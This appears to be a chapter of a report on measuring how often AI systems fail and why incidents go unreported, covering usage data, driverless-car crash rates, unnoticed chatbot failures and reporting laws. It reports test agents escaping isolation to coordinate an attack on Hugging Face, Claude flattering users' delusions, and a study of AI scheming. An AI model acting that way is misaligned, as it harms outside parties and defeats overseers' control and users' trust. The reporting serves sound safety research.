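The largest companies publish user totals. OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the total at 1.2 billion in September 2026. According to the news site PPC Land, Alphabet said in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Weekly and monthly totals are not comparable, since a person who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but is missing from most weekly totals. None of these figures shows the number of conversations or their subjects.

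Business use is harder to measure. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported that its models were processing about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per minute through its API, which other companies' software uses to access them. That is about 32 trillion tokens a day, which could be 16 billion short conversations of 2,000 tokens each or 160 million agent tasks of 200,000 tokens each. The total alone leaves the number of opportunities for failure uncertain by a factor of 100. Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported that paid monthly users of Gemini Enterprise grew 40% in one quarter. That growth rate can help estimate a trend, but an analyst cannot divide by it to get a failure rate.

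For open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, even the developer may not know how much use they get. Google says people have downloaded its Gemma models more than 900 million times, but a download may sit unused or run a service with thousands of customers. Abraham and colleagues had the same problem with deepfake tools. As a stand-in for use, they counted the stars people had given eight popular tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code, halving each star's weight every 24 months. Their main finding, a lasting rise in deepfake incidents from 2022, also held with half-lives of 6 and 12 months. But every version assumes that stars track use, and the researchers accept that their results describe reporting relative to how available the tools were.

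Breakdowns by country and age are also scarce. Mengesha and colleagues had to apply a single US share to every month and treat users of all ages alike, although most of the widely reported suicide cases involve teenagers. The rate among teenagers could therefore be rising even if the average rate is falling.

### Crash rates for self-driving cars

Miles driven are a natural measure of exposure for self-driving cars, but US federal rules require companies to report only their crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage voluntarily. Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the whole industry's mileage by scaling up Waymo's, using estimates of its market share that ranged from 49% to 68%. They calculated that the rate of reported crashes fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, even though the number rose from 537 to 1,021. Some of this fall may come from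 a change in what was counted, because in June 2025 the government stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used only Waymo's miles to calculate crash rates. The study began with 1,692 federal crash records for all companies from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. Excluding incidents that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, incidents that were not really crashes, and two that lacked descriptions left 736.

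Most of these were still too minor to compare with police records of human crashes. Drivers often don't report small collisions to the police, and even injury crashes go unreported about a third of the time in the United States. Teoh and colleagues read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars.

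Those 64 incidents over about 50 million miles give a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The human rate in the same areas and years was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. If the researchers had kept all 372 driverless Waymo incidents, the rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, and Waymo would have looked almost twice as dangerous as human drivers. The 68% figure therefore depends heavily on how the researchers judged brief and sometimes redacted descriptions. They tried to err against Waymo by including every "maybe".

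Waymo instead raises the human benchmark for injury crashes. If 32% of these crashes go unreported, dividing the police-recorded rate by 0.68 gives an estimate of the true rate. Waymo also weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Through June 2026, it reported 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271 million driverless miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

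For injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, an 81% reduction. Both rates are less than half those Waymo reports, but the reductions are almost identical. The agreement is weaker for individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and finds a 90% reduction, while the insurance institute's figures give a human rate of 1.27 and a reduction of about 76%. Waymo also acknowledges that a national estimate of unreported crashes may fit some cities badly.

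Other studies avoid police reports or use only crashes that people are likely to report. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims in which Waymo vehicles, over 25.3 million miles, had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated. It does not correct this figure for unreported crashes because nobody has estimated how many there are. If people fail to report some human crashes of this kind, the true reduction is larger.

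Even a definition that seems objective can mean different things for driverless cars and human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, points out that companies often tow a driverless car because it cannot restart its automation, even if it has little damage. Among crashes that involved an injury, an inflated airbag or a tow, the share that happened while reversing was about ten times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted a tow only if the other vehicle was towed, no reversing crashes remained for driverless cars.

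Injury counts have a similar problem, since a driverless car may be empty. Jang found that 44% of the more severe crashes involving occupied driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 14% when the car was empty. A low injury rate may therefore partly reflect how often the cars drive without passengers. Having no one in the car to be hurt is a benefit in each crash, but it doesn't show that the cars drive more safely.

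### When one failure leads to others

So far, each failure has counted as a separate event. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 of them made contact on an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

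An analyst could count this as one failure or as 700. Counting each agent is reasonable for measuring how widely the behaviour spread, and it shows that more than half of the agents in contact joined the attack. But the agents shared information and assigned one another work, so they did not make 700 independent decisions. Dividing 700 by the number of agents launched would not give the chance that an agent working alone would attack another company.

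The choice greatly affects the error bar. If the 700 were independent, a 95% Poisson interval for the expected number would run from about 648 to 752, which looks precise. For a single event, the interval runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. However many agents took part, we can infer very little from one event about how often such attacks would happen if OpenAI ran many similar tests.

The same problem can arise in an ordinary chatbot if a faulty update causes many failures at once or users share a prompt that gets around its safeguards. Suppose failures come in independent groups of *m*, and the expected number of groups is λ. The expected number of failures is λ*m*, but the variance is λ*m*². In a Poisson model, the variance equals the mean, so using one here makes the variance *m* times too small and the interval √*m* times too narrow. If the hypothetical assistant's 882 recorded failures came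 in groups of ten, the 95% interval would widen from 824–940 to about 698–1,066. A developer can allow for this by recording which failures share a cause and calculating the interval from the number and sizes of the groups.

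## Failures that users do not notice

Users notice only 600 of the hypothetical assistant's 3,000 failures. Even if all 600 led to a report, instead of the actual 30, the developer would see only 0.6 failures per 100,000 conversations, a fifth of the true rate and less than a third of the forecast. The other 2,400 failures can enter the record only if someone other than the user looks for them.

### Why a user may see nothing wrong

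Many users lack the knowledge to check an answer, which is often why they asked. *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* describes a physician who used AI to write up medical visits and assumed the notes were accurate, even for visits in languages the physician didn't speak. Other users could check but don't. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year despite court sanctions. Court filings have other readers with a reason to check them, which private chats usually lack.

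A harmful answer may also be what the user hoped to hear. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations in which Anthropic's assistant Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were prophets or the targets of a conspiracy. In other conversations, Claude called users' partners "narcissistic" or "abusive", and some users decided to end relationships based on its judgments. If Claude was wrong, the partner was harmed without ever seeing the conversation.

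Bias may be invisible in any single case. Suppose an AI tool rejects 50% of the men who apply for a job and 60% of equally qualified women. A manager with 20 applicants of each sex would see, on average, only two more women than men rejected, which could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 of each, the average difference would be 100, which chance could not plausibly explain.

Faulty code may run correctly for months until an unusual input exposes the fault. The person responsible may never have read the code, because AI agents now do much of the work out of sight. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, agents wrote more than 99% of the code that went into the project in 41% of cases, and agents such as Claude Code asked a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One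 scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another tried a few functions of the finished program without reading the code.

### How many failures leave no sign

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how often users react to a failure. They took a random sample of 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older OpenAI models, after excluding immediate refusals and conversations tagged as explicit or adversarial. Three AI models marked each conversation for signs such as factual errors, user corrections or expressions of frustration. Claude Opus 4.6 then used a summary of these marks, without the conversation itself, to classify whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted. It identified failures in 62,557 conversations.

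| Kind of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible: the user reacted | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible: the user gave no sign of a problem | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some problems and not others | 5,557 | 9% |

Potts and Sudhof conclude that monitoring for complaints and corrections would catch just 12% of failures. Such monitoring would presumably flag the mixed conversations too, so 21% is a fairer figure for the share of failed conversations it could find. That is close to the hypothetical assistant's 20%, but there are several reasons not to treat the remaining 79% as the share of failures that users miss.

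Users who give no sign of trouble may still have noticed it. The most common pattern among the invisible failures was what the researchers call the walkaway, in which the user stops writing although the assistant hasn't met their need. Some of these users must have seen that the answer was useless and gone elsewhere. A developer who searches logs for complaints will find none in either case, but whether the user noticed matters a great deal for harm, because a user who recognises bad medical advice is much less likely to follow it.

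In 63% of the conversations, users sent only one message, so no later message could have revealed a problem with the answer. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with more than one turn, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%.

The labels are uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed well on the kind of failure (0.84 after correcting for chance), but both were reading the same summaries. When each judged the full conversations, their agreement fell to 0.62. Neither figure measures agreement with human experts. The definition of failure was also very broad, since it included competent answers to a slightly different question from the one the user meant. Users may overlook a different share of rare and dangerous failures.

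To see whether the results still apply, the researchers had four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. Their invisibility was almost inevitable, because users never saw the new answers and so couldn't react to them. The lower failure rate is more informative, although some of the answers Opus 4.6 graded were its own.

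The share of failures that are visible also depends on the user's skill. A second study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), analysed about 21,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 and had a model rate each user's skill with AI. Among the least skilled users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the most skilled. The most skilled users had failures in more of their conversations (64%, against 24%), probably because they attempted harder tasks. Combining these rates with the share of failures that were visible gives a purely visible failure in about 38 of every 100 conversations for the most skilled users and about 3 of every 100 for the least skilled. The most skilled users' conversations were therefore about 13 times as likely to contain a purely visible failure, but less than three times as likely to contain any failure.

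If a developer attracts many new and inexperienced users, complaints per conversation could fall even if the model is as unreliable as before. The size of the effect is hard to judge from this study, because the model used to rate users counted them as skilled partly for questioning and refining the AI's answers. Some of the link between skill and visible failures therefore results from how skill was measured.

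### Approval of harmful answers

Developers often judge quality by user ratings. Sharma and colleagues found evidence that these ratings can mislead developers about harms that users welcome. They used a privacy-preserving tool to have AI models classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 by "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could lead someone to believe false things, adopt moral judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values.

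The potential to distort a user's view of reality was severe in 0.076% of conversations, such as those in which Claude confirmed a delusion or gave fabricated information. At that rate, the hypothetical assistant would have 76,000 such conversations among its 100 million each month. The users in these conversations did not necessarily come to believe anything false. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. Sharma and colleagues regard this as a likely lower bound, since people may not realise that they have been misled, or may realise it later and never return to the chat to say so. Most of the users who had adopted such beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret.

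The researchers then classified over 500,000 conversations from a separate set that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Approval was above average for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and for those where users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, which the researchers attribute to the regret that many of these users expressed.

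A satisfaction score can therefore improve as a system becomes more harmful. Suppose users approve of 80% of ordinary conversations and 90% of conversations in which an assistant endorses a false belief. If an update increases these harmful conversations from 1% to 2% of those rated, overall approval rises from 80.1% to 80.2%. A developer who withdraws updates only when approval falls would keep this one.

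The rating data do not prove that users prefer distorted answers. They come only from people who chose to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which replies people will like. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the replies it scored highest did not greatly change the share of disempowering ones. Training on approval may therefore do little to discourage these failures, but this test doesn't show that it makes them much more common.

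### How often people catch errors

Nobody knows how many errors AI systems make in ordinary use, but researchers can measure the share that people catch by giving them tasks with known answers.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 31 times (65%).

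Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's cited sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The groups are small, and a physician who already found the AI convincing may have been more willing to see support in its sources. Still, the difference suggests that citations, which are meant to help people check an answer, can make errors harder to catch.

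The 65% excludes cases in which the physician's first answer was also wrong. The study's counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and that the physician's final answer was right in the same 31 of those, or about a third. The physicians also had to form their own view first, which probably made them more alert to errors than people who see the AI's answer straight away.

Even experts can miss an AI system's errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the later ones.

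Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct, failed a visible check, or contained a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily identified the code that failed a check, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A developer could therefore change how many errors people correct by redesigning the interface, without changing the model.

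### Checks that do not depend on the user

**Outcome follow-up** means checking what happened after someone used the AI's work. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 code changes for 90 days after projects accepted them and searched for signs that programmers had later undone them. It found such signs for 11.5% of changes by people, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by an agent called Devin. The rates for three other agents were statistically indistinguishable from the rate for people. Users choose which tasks to give each agent, so the differences may partly reflect the difficulty of the work.

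This check took fairly little work because the later history of the code was public. It misses faults that nobody found within 90 days and faults that programmers fixed without calling the fix a reversal. It may also count some changes as reversed when they were not, because the search looked for reversals affecting each change's most heavily edited file, and a later reversal could undo other work in that file.

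Security flaws are especially easy for users to miss, since a program can work well for years with a flaw that no attacker has found. Kraishan searched the code directly for suspicious patterns and found them in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of people's. *SWE-chat*, by contrast, found that code written almost entirely by agents introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code written by people alone. The studies used different samples and detection methods, and Kraishan's was limited to public projects with more than 100 stars, so neither result gives a general rate.

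Following up on medical advice would take much more work. The hypothetical assistant's developer would have to contact users weeks later, with their consent, and ask what they did and what a doctor found. Users who were seriously harmed might be the least able to reply.

**Expert re-review** can find errors that the user lacked the knowledge to see. Its main drawback is the time it takes, especially for rare failures. At 3 failures per 100,000 conversations, experts would have to read a million randomly chosen conversations to expect 30 failures, which would take about 83,000 hours at five minutes each. If all the failures are dangerous medical advice and the experts read only health conversations, where the rate is 60 per 100,000, they would need to read 50,000 conversations, which would take about 4,200 hours. They would still miss failures in conversations that the developer isn't allowed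 to read, and they cannot tell from a transcript whether advice was wrong because the user left out an important symptom.

AI can do some of the checking, but it also creates work. Liu and colleagues inserted citation errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether models could find them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score for accuracy and completeness implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. It also needed an average of 15 steps per excerpt.

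**Seeded errors** measure how well reviewers catch errors. The developer mixes known errors into the material being reviewed and counts how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 60 of 100, the developer can estimate that they catch roughly 50% to 70% of similar real errors.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) used this method with 12 experts who reviewed an AI system's scores for teaching videos. The researchers changed some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale and asked the experts how far they agreed with each score. Using the experts' ratings to tell a planted error from a correct score would succeed about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

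Deliberately planted errors take effort to make well. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their 34 altered scores, for reasons such as unclear expert consensus. They also chose errors that experts could verify from the video alone, so the result may not apply to subtler errors. A developer can't ethically test ordinary users by giving them dangerous medical advice, and volunteers who know they are in a study may pay closer attention.

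**Surveys of affected third parties** can reach people who never used the AI. A clinic could ask patients whether the AI's notes match what they said, which would be especially useful when the physician doesn't speak their language. Finding and interviewing these people takes staff time, and a chatbot developer usually can't identify the partner or neighbour whom a user discussed. Contacting that person could also expose the user's private conversation. Surveys miss people who don't know that AI affected them. A rejected job applicant may know that the employer used AI but be unable to tell that it was biased. To detect the bias, the employer has to compare decisions across many applicants, using data on their sex or ethnicity as well as their qualifications.

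## Why noticed failures go unreported

Users notice 600 of the hypothetical assistant's 3,000 failures but send its developer only 30 reports. Mengesha and colleagues describe the stages at which the other 570 can drop out. Someone has to attribute the failure to AI, a record of it has to survive, someone has to disclose it, a database has to pick it up, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The 30 reports might come about like this:

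| Stage | Why failures drop out | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed by the user | | 600 |
| Attributed to AI | The user blames their own wording | 400 |
| Recorded | The user deletes the chat | 200 |
| Disclosed | The user tells only friends | 60 |
| Captured | The user complains on social media, not to the developer | 30 |
| Within scope | The developer accepts every report of dangerous advice | 30 |

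The shares that pass each stage multiply, so most failures can go unreported even if no single stage loses most of them. A failure with a 60% chance of passing each of five stages has only an 8% chance of passing them all. A public database would probably contain none of the 30 reports, because the main databases rely on news stories and these reports went to the developer.

### Which harms survive

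The harms most likely to reach a public database are sudden, dramatic and obviously connected with AI, and affect English speakers who can make themselves heard. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking reply spreads on social media until the company issues a statement. Algorithmic bias that someone takes to court has a moderate chance of inclusion. Among the least likely to be included is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

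Some well-known harms are hard to record in a database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the harm began or ended, and an editor could enter it as one incident or as one for each family. A similar counting problem arises when a popular chatbot misleads thousands of people in much the same way.

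Companies know about many failures that outsiders never see, but they have reasons not to report them. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a written account of harm may become evidence against the company in court. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes but aren't labeled as harms. The recorded count may therefore miss failures that companies have filed under names nobody would search for.

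The purpose of a reporting system also affects what people report, because they are less willing to volunteer a mistake to an agency that may fine them for it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible.

### The main public collections

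The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them. Most submit articles they happen to read, although some run regular searches. Human editors decide whether each submission describes a new incident, and they had accepted 1,460 incidents. The count could fall noticeably if several of the busiest contributors lost interest.

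The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could have led to an incident). It uses language models to classify groups of related articles from a news service. Because it processes articles in four-day windows, a story that returns to the news weeks later, for instance when a lawsuit begins, may appear as a new incident. Its total can therefore overstate the number of separate events in the news and still omit most of the harms that occur.

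MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, type of risk and severity, so it is not an independent third count. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial in which two reviewers classified ten incidents independently. Their agreement on severity, corrected for chance, was only 0.31. Several models agreed with the reviewers' final, negotiated labels at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but that is a low standard. A small change in the tracker's number of severe incidents therefore means little.

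The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, a Help Net Security article about Stanford's AI Index. The OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026.

The 55% rise in incidents in the AI Incident Database could come from more use, more failures per use, or a larger share of failures reaching the database. ChatGPT's growth is a rough measure of the increase in use. If its weekly users grew steadily between the totals for January 2024, January 2025 (300 million) and December 2025, it averaged about 2.6 times as many in 2025 as in 2024. Recorded incidents per user would then have fallen by about 40%.

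The 40% fall could reflect a change in the failure rate, in the share of failures that reach the database, or in both, so it doesn't show that AI became safer, even if ChatGPT's growth is typical of AI as a whole. The failure rate rose by about 20% if that share halved, perhaps because bad chatbot replies stopped being news, but fell by about 70% if the share doubled.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to allow for changing publicity. They searched the social network X for screenshots and shared chats in which AI systems seemed to covertly pursue goals that their users or developers did not intend, or to behave in related ways. News-based databases tend to miss such technical incidents. The researchers identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 from more than 183,000 transcripts. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while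 posts discussing the subject rose only 1.7-fold.

Growing interest in the subject therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole rise. But the comparison does not account for the growing use of AI agents, which gives people more chances to see such behaviour. People who see it may also have become more likely to post a screenshot, which would raise the incident count faster than the general discussion.

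### What the law requires

Mandatory reporting could reduce the dependence on journalists and volunteers. But as of December 2026, the main European and American laws cover only a small fraction of failures.

| Law | Who must report | To whom and how fast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay | In force |
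| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities, within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most disruptive incidents | Little practical effect until December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
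| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The state, within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Both EU articles concern "serious incidents", such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. Companies that use a high-risk system must also pass on what they learn about such incidents.

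*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponed rules include the definition of a high-risk system, so Article 73 will have little to apply to until those dates. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

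The amendments did not defer the obligations for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Those obligations have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

SB 53 is narrower. Its "critical safety incidents" include death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The RAISE Act covers similar events. If the hypothetical assistant's dangerous medical advice put one user in hospital, the developer might have to report it under Article 55 but probably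 not under either state law.

None of these laws requires the authorities to publish individual reports. California exempts them from public-records requests, though from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU reports under the two articles go to different authorities, and that nothing requires the reports to be combined or published. Outside analysts will therefore learn little from these reporting duties, at least at first.

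Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI incident reporting as of May 2026, but Wei and Heim count a 2023 Chinese regulation as one such requirement because it makes generative AI services report illegal content to the government. In the United States, H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define kinds of AI incident and create a path towards federal reporting. McGregor expects disputes over the bill's terms and thresholds, and advises governments to start with security incidents, since they already have experience collecting reports of those.

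### How much goes unreported

Drug safety offers the best evidence on how much a reporting system can miss. Hazell and Shakir reviewed studies of side-effect reporting and found that a median of 94% went unreported, with the middle half of the studies ranging from 82% to 98%. An analyst estimating the true number of side effects would have to multiply the reports by about 6 if 82% were missing and by 50 if 98% were.

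Usually only one person witnesses each of the hypothetical assistant's failures, but reporting rates can be high where many people can report the same event. For example, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation authority's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. At least ten other sources supplement the main one. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that other sources had also submitted.

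A product's age and publicity can change the share of cases that people report. For some drugs, reports peaked about two years after launch and then declined. This pattern is known as the Weber effect, but many newer drugs do not show it. A safety warning, news story or lawsuit can prompt people to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. If a news story about the hypothetical assistant led users to report 15% of the failures they notice instead of 5%, the developer would receive 90 reports instead of 30, even though the assistant had not changed.

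Reports to the FDA about surgical robots show how hard such changes are to interpret. These robots are surgeon-controlled instruments, not AI systems, but the FDA uses the same database for medical devices that contain AI. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013. The annual number of reports had risen about 32-fold since 2006, largely because surgeons were using the robots much more. But reported events per 100,000 operations also rose, from an average of about 550 in 2004–2011 to about 1,000 in 2013, while reported injuries and deaths stayed close to 83 per 100,000 from 2007.

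The robots may have begun to malfunction more often without hurting more patients. Or manufacturers, who with distributors submitted 98% of the reports, may have begun to report minor malfunctions they had previously left out. The counts alone don't show which happened. The stable figure for injuries and deaths is more reassuring, because manufacturers are legally required to report serious cases, but it still depends on how well they complied.

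The reports also lacked information analysts would need. About 46% omitted the type of surgery, and 160 reports describing a patient injury were filed as malfunctions or "other". If a report on a device containing AI records only a wrong reading, an analyst may not be able to tell whether the software was responsible.

### Estimating the share that people report

The most direct way to estimate the reporting rate is to follow up known cases. Suppose the assistant's developer searches its logs and finds 200 conversations in which a user pointed out dangerous advice, and 10 of those users (5%) also sent a report. Dividing the 30 reports by 5% gives an estimate of 600 noticed failures. With only 10 reporters in the sample, the 95% interval for the reporting rate runs from about 2.4% to 9%, so the number of noticed failures could be from about 330 to 1,240.

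The follow-up probably overestimates the reporting rate, because people who complain in the chat are likely more willing to send a report than people who silently give up. The estimate of noticed failures would then be too low. It also leaves out the 2,400 failures that users did not notice.

A second method links the reports to a complete record of cases. Abraham and colleagues used California's mandatory collision reports as the complete record and compared the AI Incident Database with them. For the hypothetical assistant, a hospital could supply such a record by reviewing every conversation between its staff and the assistant. If the hospital found 40 failures that staff had noticed, and 2 of them appeared among the developer's reports, the estimated reporting rate would again be 5%. But the interval would run from below 1% to about 17%, and hospital staff may report more readily than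 other users.

The timing of repeat reports can reveal a reporting rate without any outside record. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) developed this approach in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, using residents' reports to city authorities about problems such as damaged trees. A neighbourhood that sends few reports may have few problems, or its residents may rarely report them. The first report about a tree shows that the problem exists, and the timing of further reports about the same tree shows how readily people report it.

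The method assumes that people report a given problem independently and at a constant average rate λ. The estimate is

λ = reports after the first ÷ time observed after the first,

with both quantities added up over all incidents. Suppose the city observes three fallen trees for 10, 20 and 30 days after their first reports and receives 2, 1 and 3 further reports. The rate is 6/60, or 0.1 a day, so the first report of a fallen tree arrives after 10 days on average. The chance that nobody reports a tree during *T* days is *e*^(−λ*T*). If workers on their rounds clear every fallen tree after 10 days, about 37% will never appear in the reports.

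The estimated reporting rate depends on when the observation period for each tree ends. If it ended just before the second report, the analyst would never count any further reports and the estimate would always be zero. Liu and colleagues instead ended it when the city inspected or worked on the tree, or after a fixed limit such as 100 days.

In New York, people took an estimated average of 2.2 days to report a typical hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a typical problem with roots, sewers or pavements, the average was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. For the same type of problem, some neighbourhoods reported about three times as quickly as others. The differences between types of problem were larger. Other things being equal, people reported hazards at about 20 times the rate of root problems. The number of reported incidents per tree was a poor guide to how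 quickly a neighbourhood reported problems, and was slightly lower where people reported more quickly.

This method suits public problems that several people can encounter separately, so it doesn't work for a single bad reply in a private chat, which has no other witnesses. A developer could apply it to a fault that affects many users, such as an update that makes the assistant recommend the wrong dose of a common medicine. But the reporting rate would depend on both how many people ask about that medicine and how willing they are to report a wrong answer. The developer could therefore use the rate to estimate how quickly it would hear of such a fault, but not what share of affected users report it.

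### Why one correction factor is not enough

If users report 5% of the failures they notice overall, multiplying every count of reports by 20 gives wrong estimates when they report some failures more readily than others. For example, suppose users of the hypothetical assistant report 20% of the serious failures they notice and 2% of the minor ones.

| | Noticed failures | Reports | Reports × 20 |
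|---|---|---|---|
| First month, serious | 100 | 20 | 400 |
| First month, minor | 500 | 10 | 200 |
| **First month, total** | **600** | **30** | **600** |
| Second month, serious | 200 | 40 | 800 |
| Second month, minor | 250 | 5 | 100 |
| **Second month, total** | **450** | **45** | **900** |

In the first month, the corrected total is right only because the developer derived the factor from the same mix of failures. The estimate for serious failures is four times too high, and the estimate for minor ones is less than half the true number. In the second month, the corrected total rises by half, although the true total falls by a quarter.

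Differences of this size are realistic. In Hazell and Shakir's review, some studies of general practice found that doctors failed to report a median of 95% of all side effects but only 80% of the more serious ones. Correcting for this would mean multiplying the reported counts by 20 and 5, respectively. In most of the hospital studies, however, underreporting of serious side effects remained around 95%. A developer therefore can't assume that people will report the most serious failures, even though these matter most for tail risk.

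When some groups of users report failures less often than others, the developer can misjudge who is at risk. Suppose English speakers and speakers of other languages each notice 300 of the assistant's failures, but English speakers report 8% of them and the others 2%. The developer receives 24 reports from the first group and 6 from the second, and multiplying both counts by the same factor to correct for underreporting preserves this fourfold gap. If the developer then concentrates on failures in English, it will neglect users who are just as likely to encounter a failure.

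Different periods also need separate factors, because reporting rates change. After the news story that tripled reporting, multiplying the 90 reports by the old factor of 20 would give 1,800 noticed failures instead of the correct 600. The developer would have to repeat its follow-up of known cases after any major publicity, redesign of the reporting form or change in who uses the assistant.

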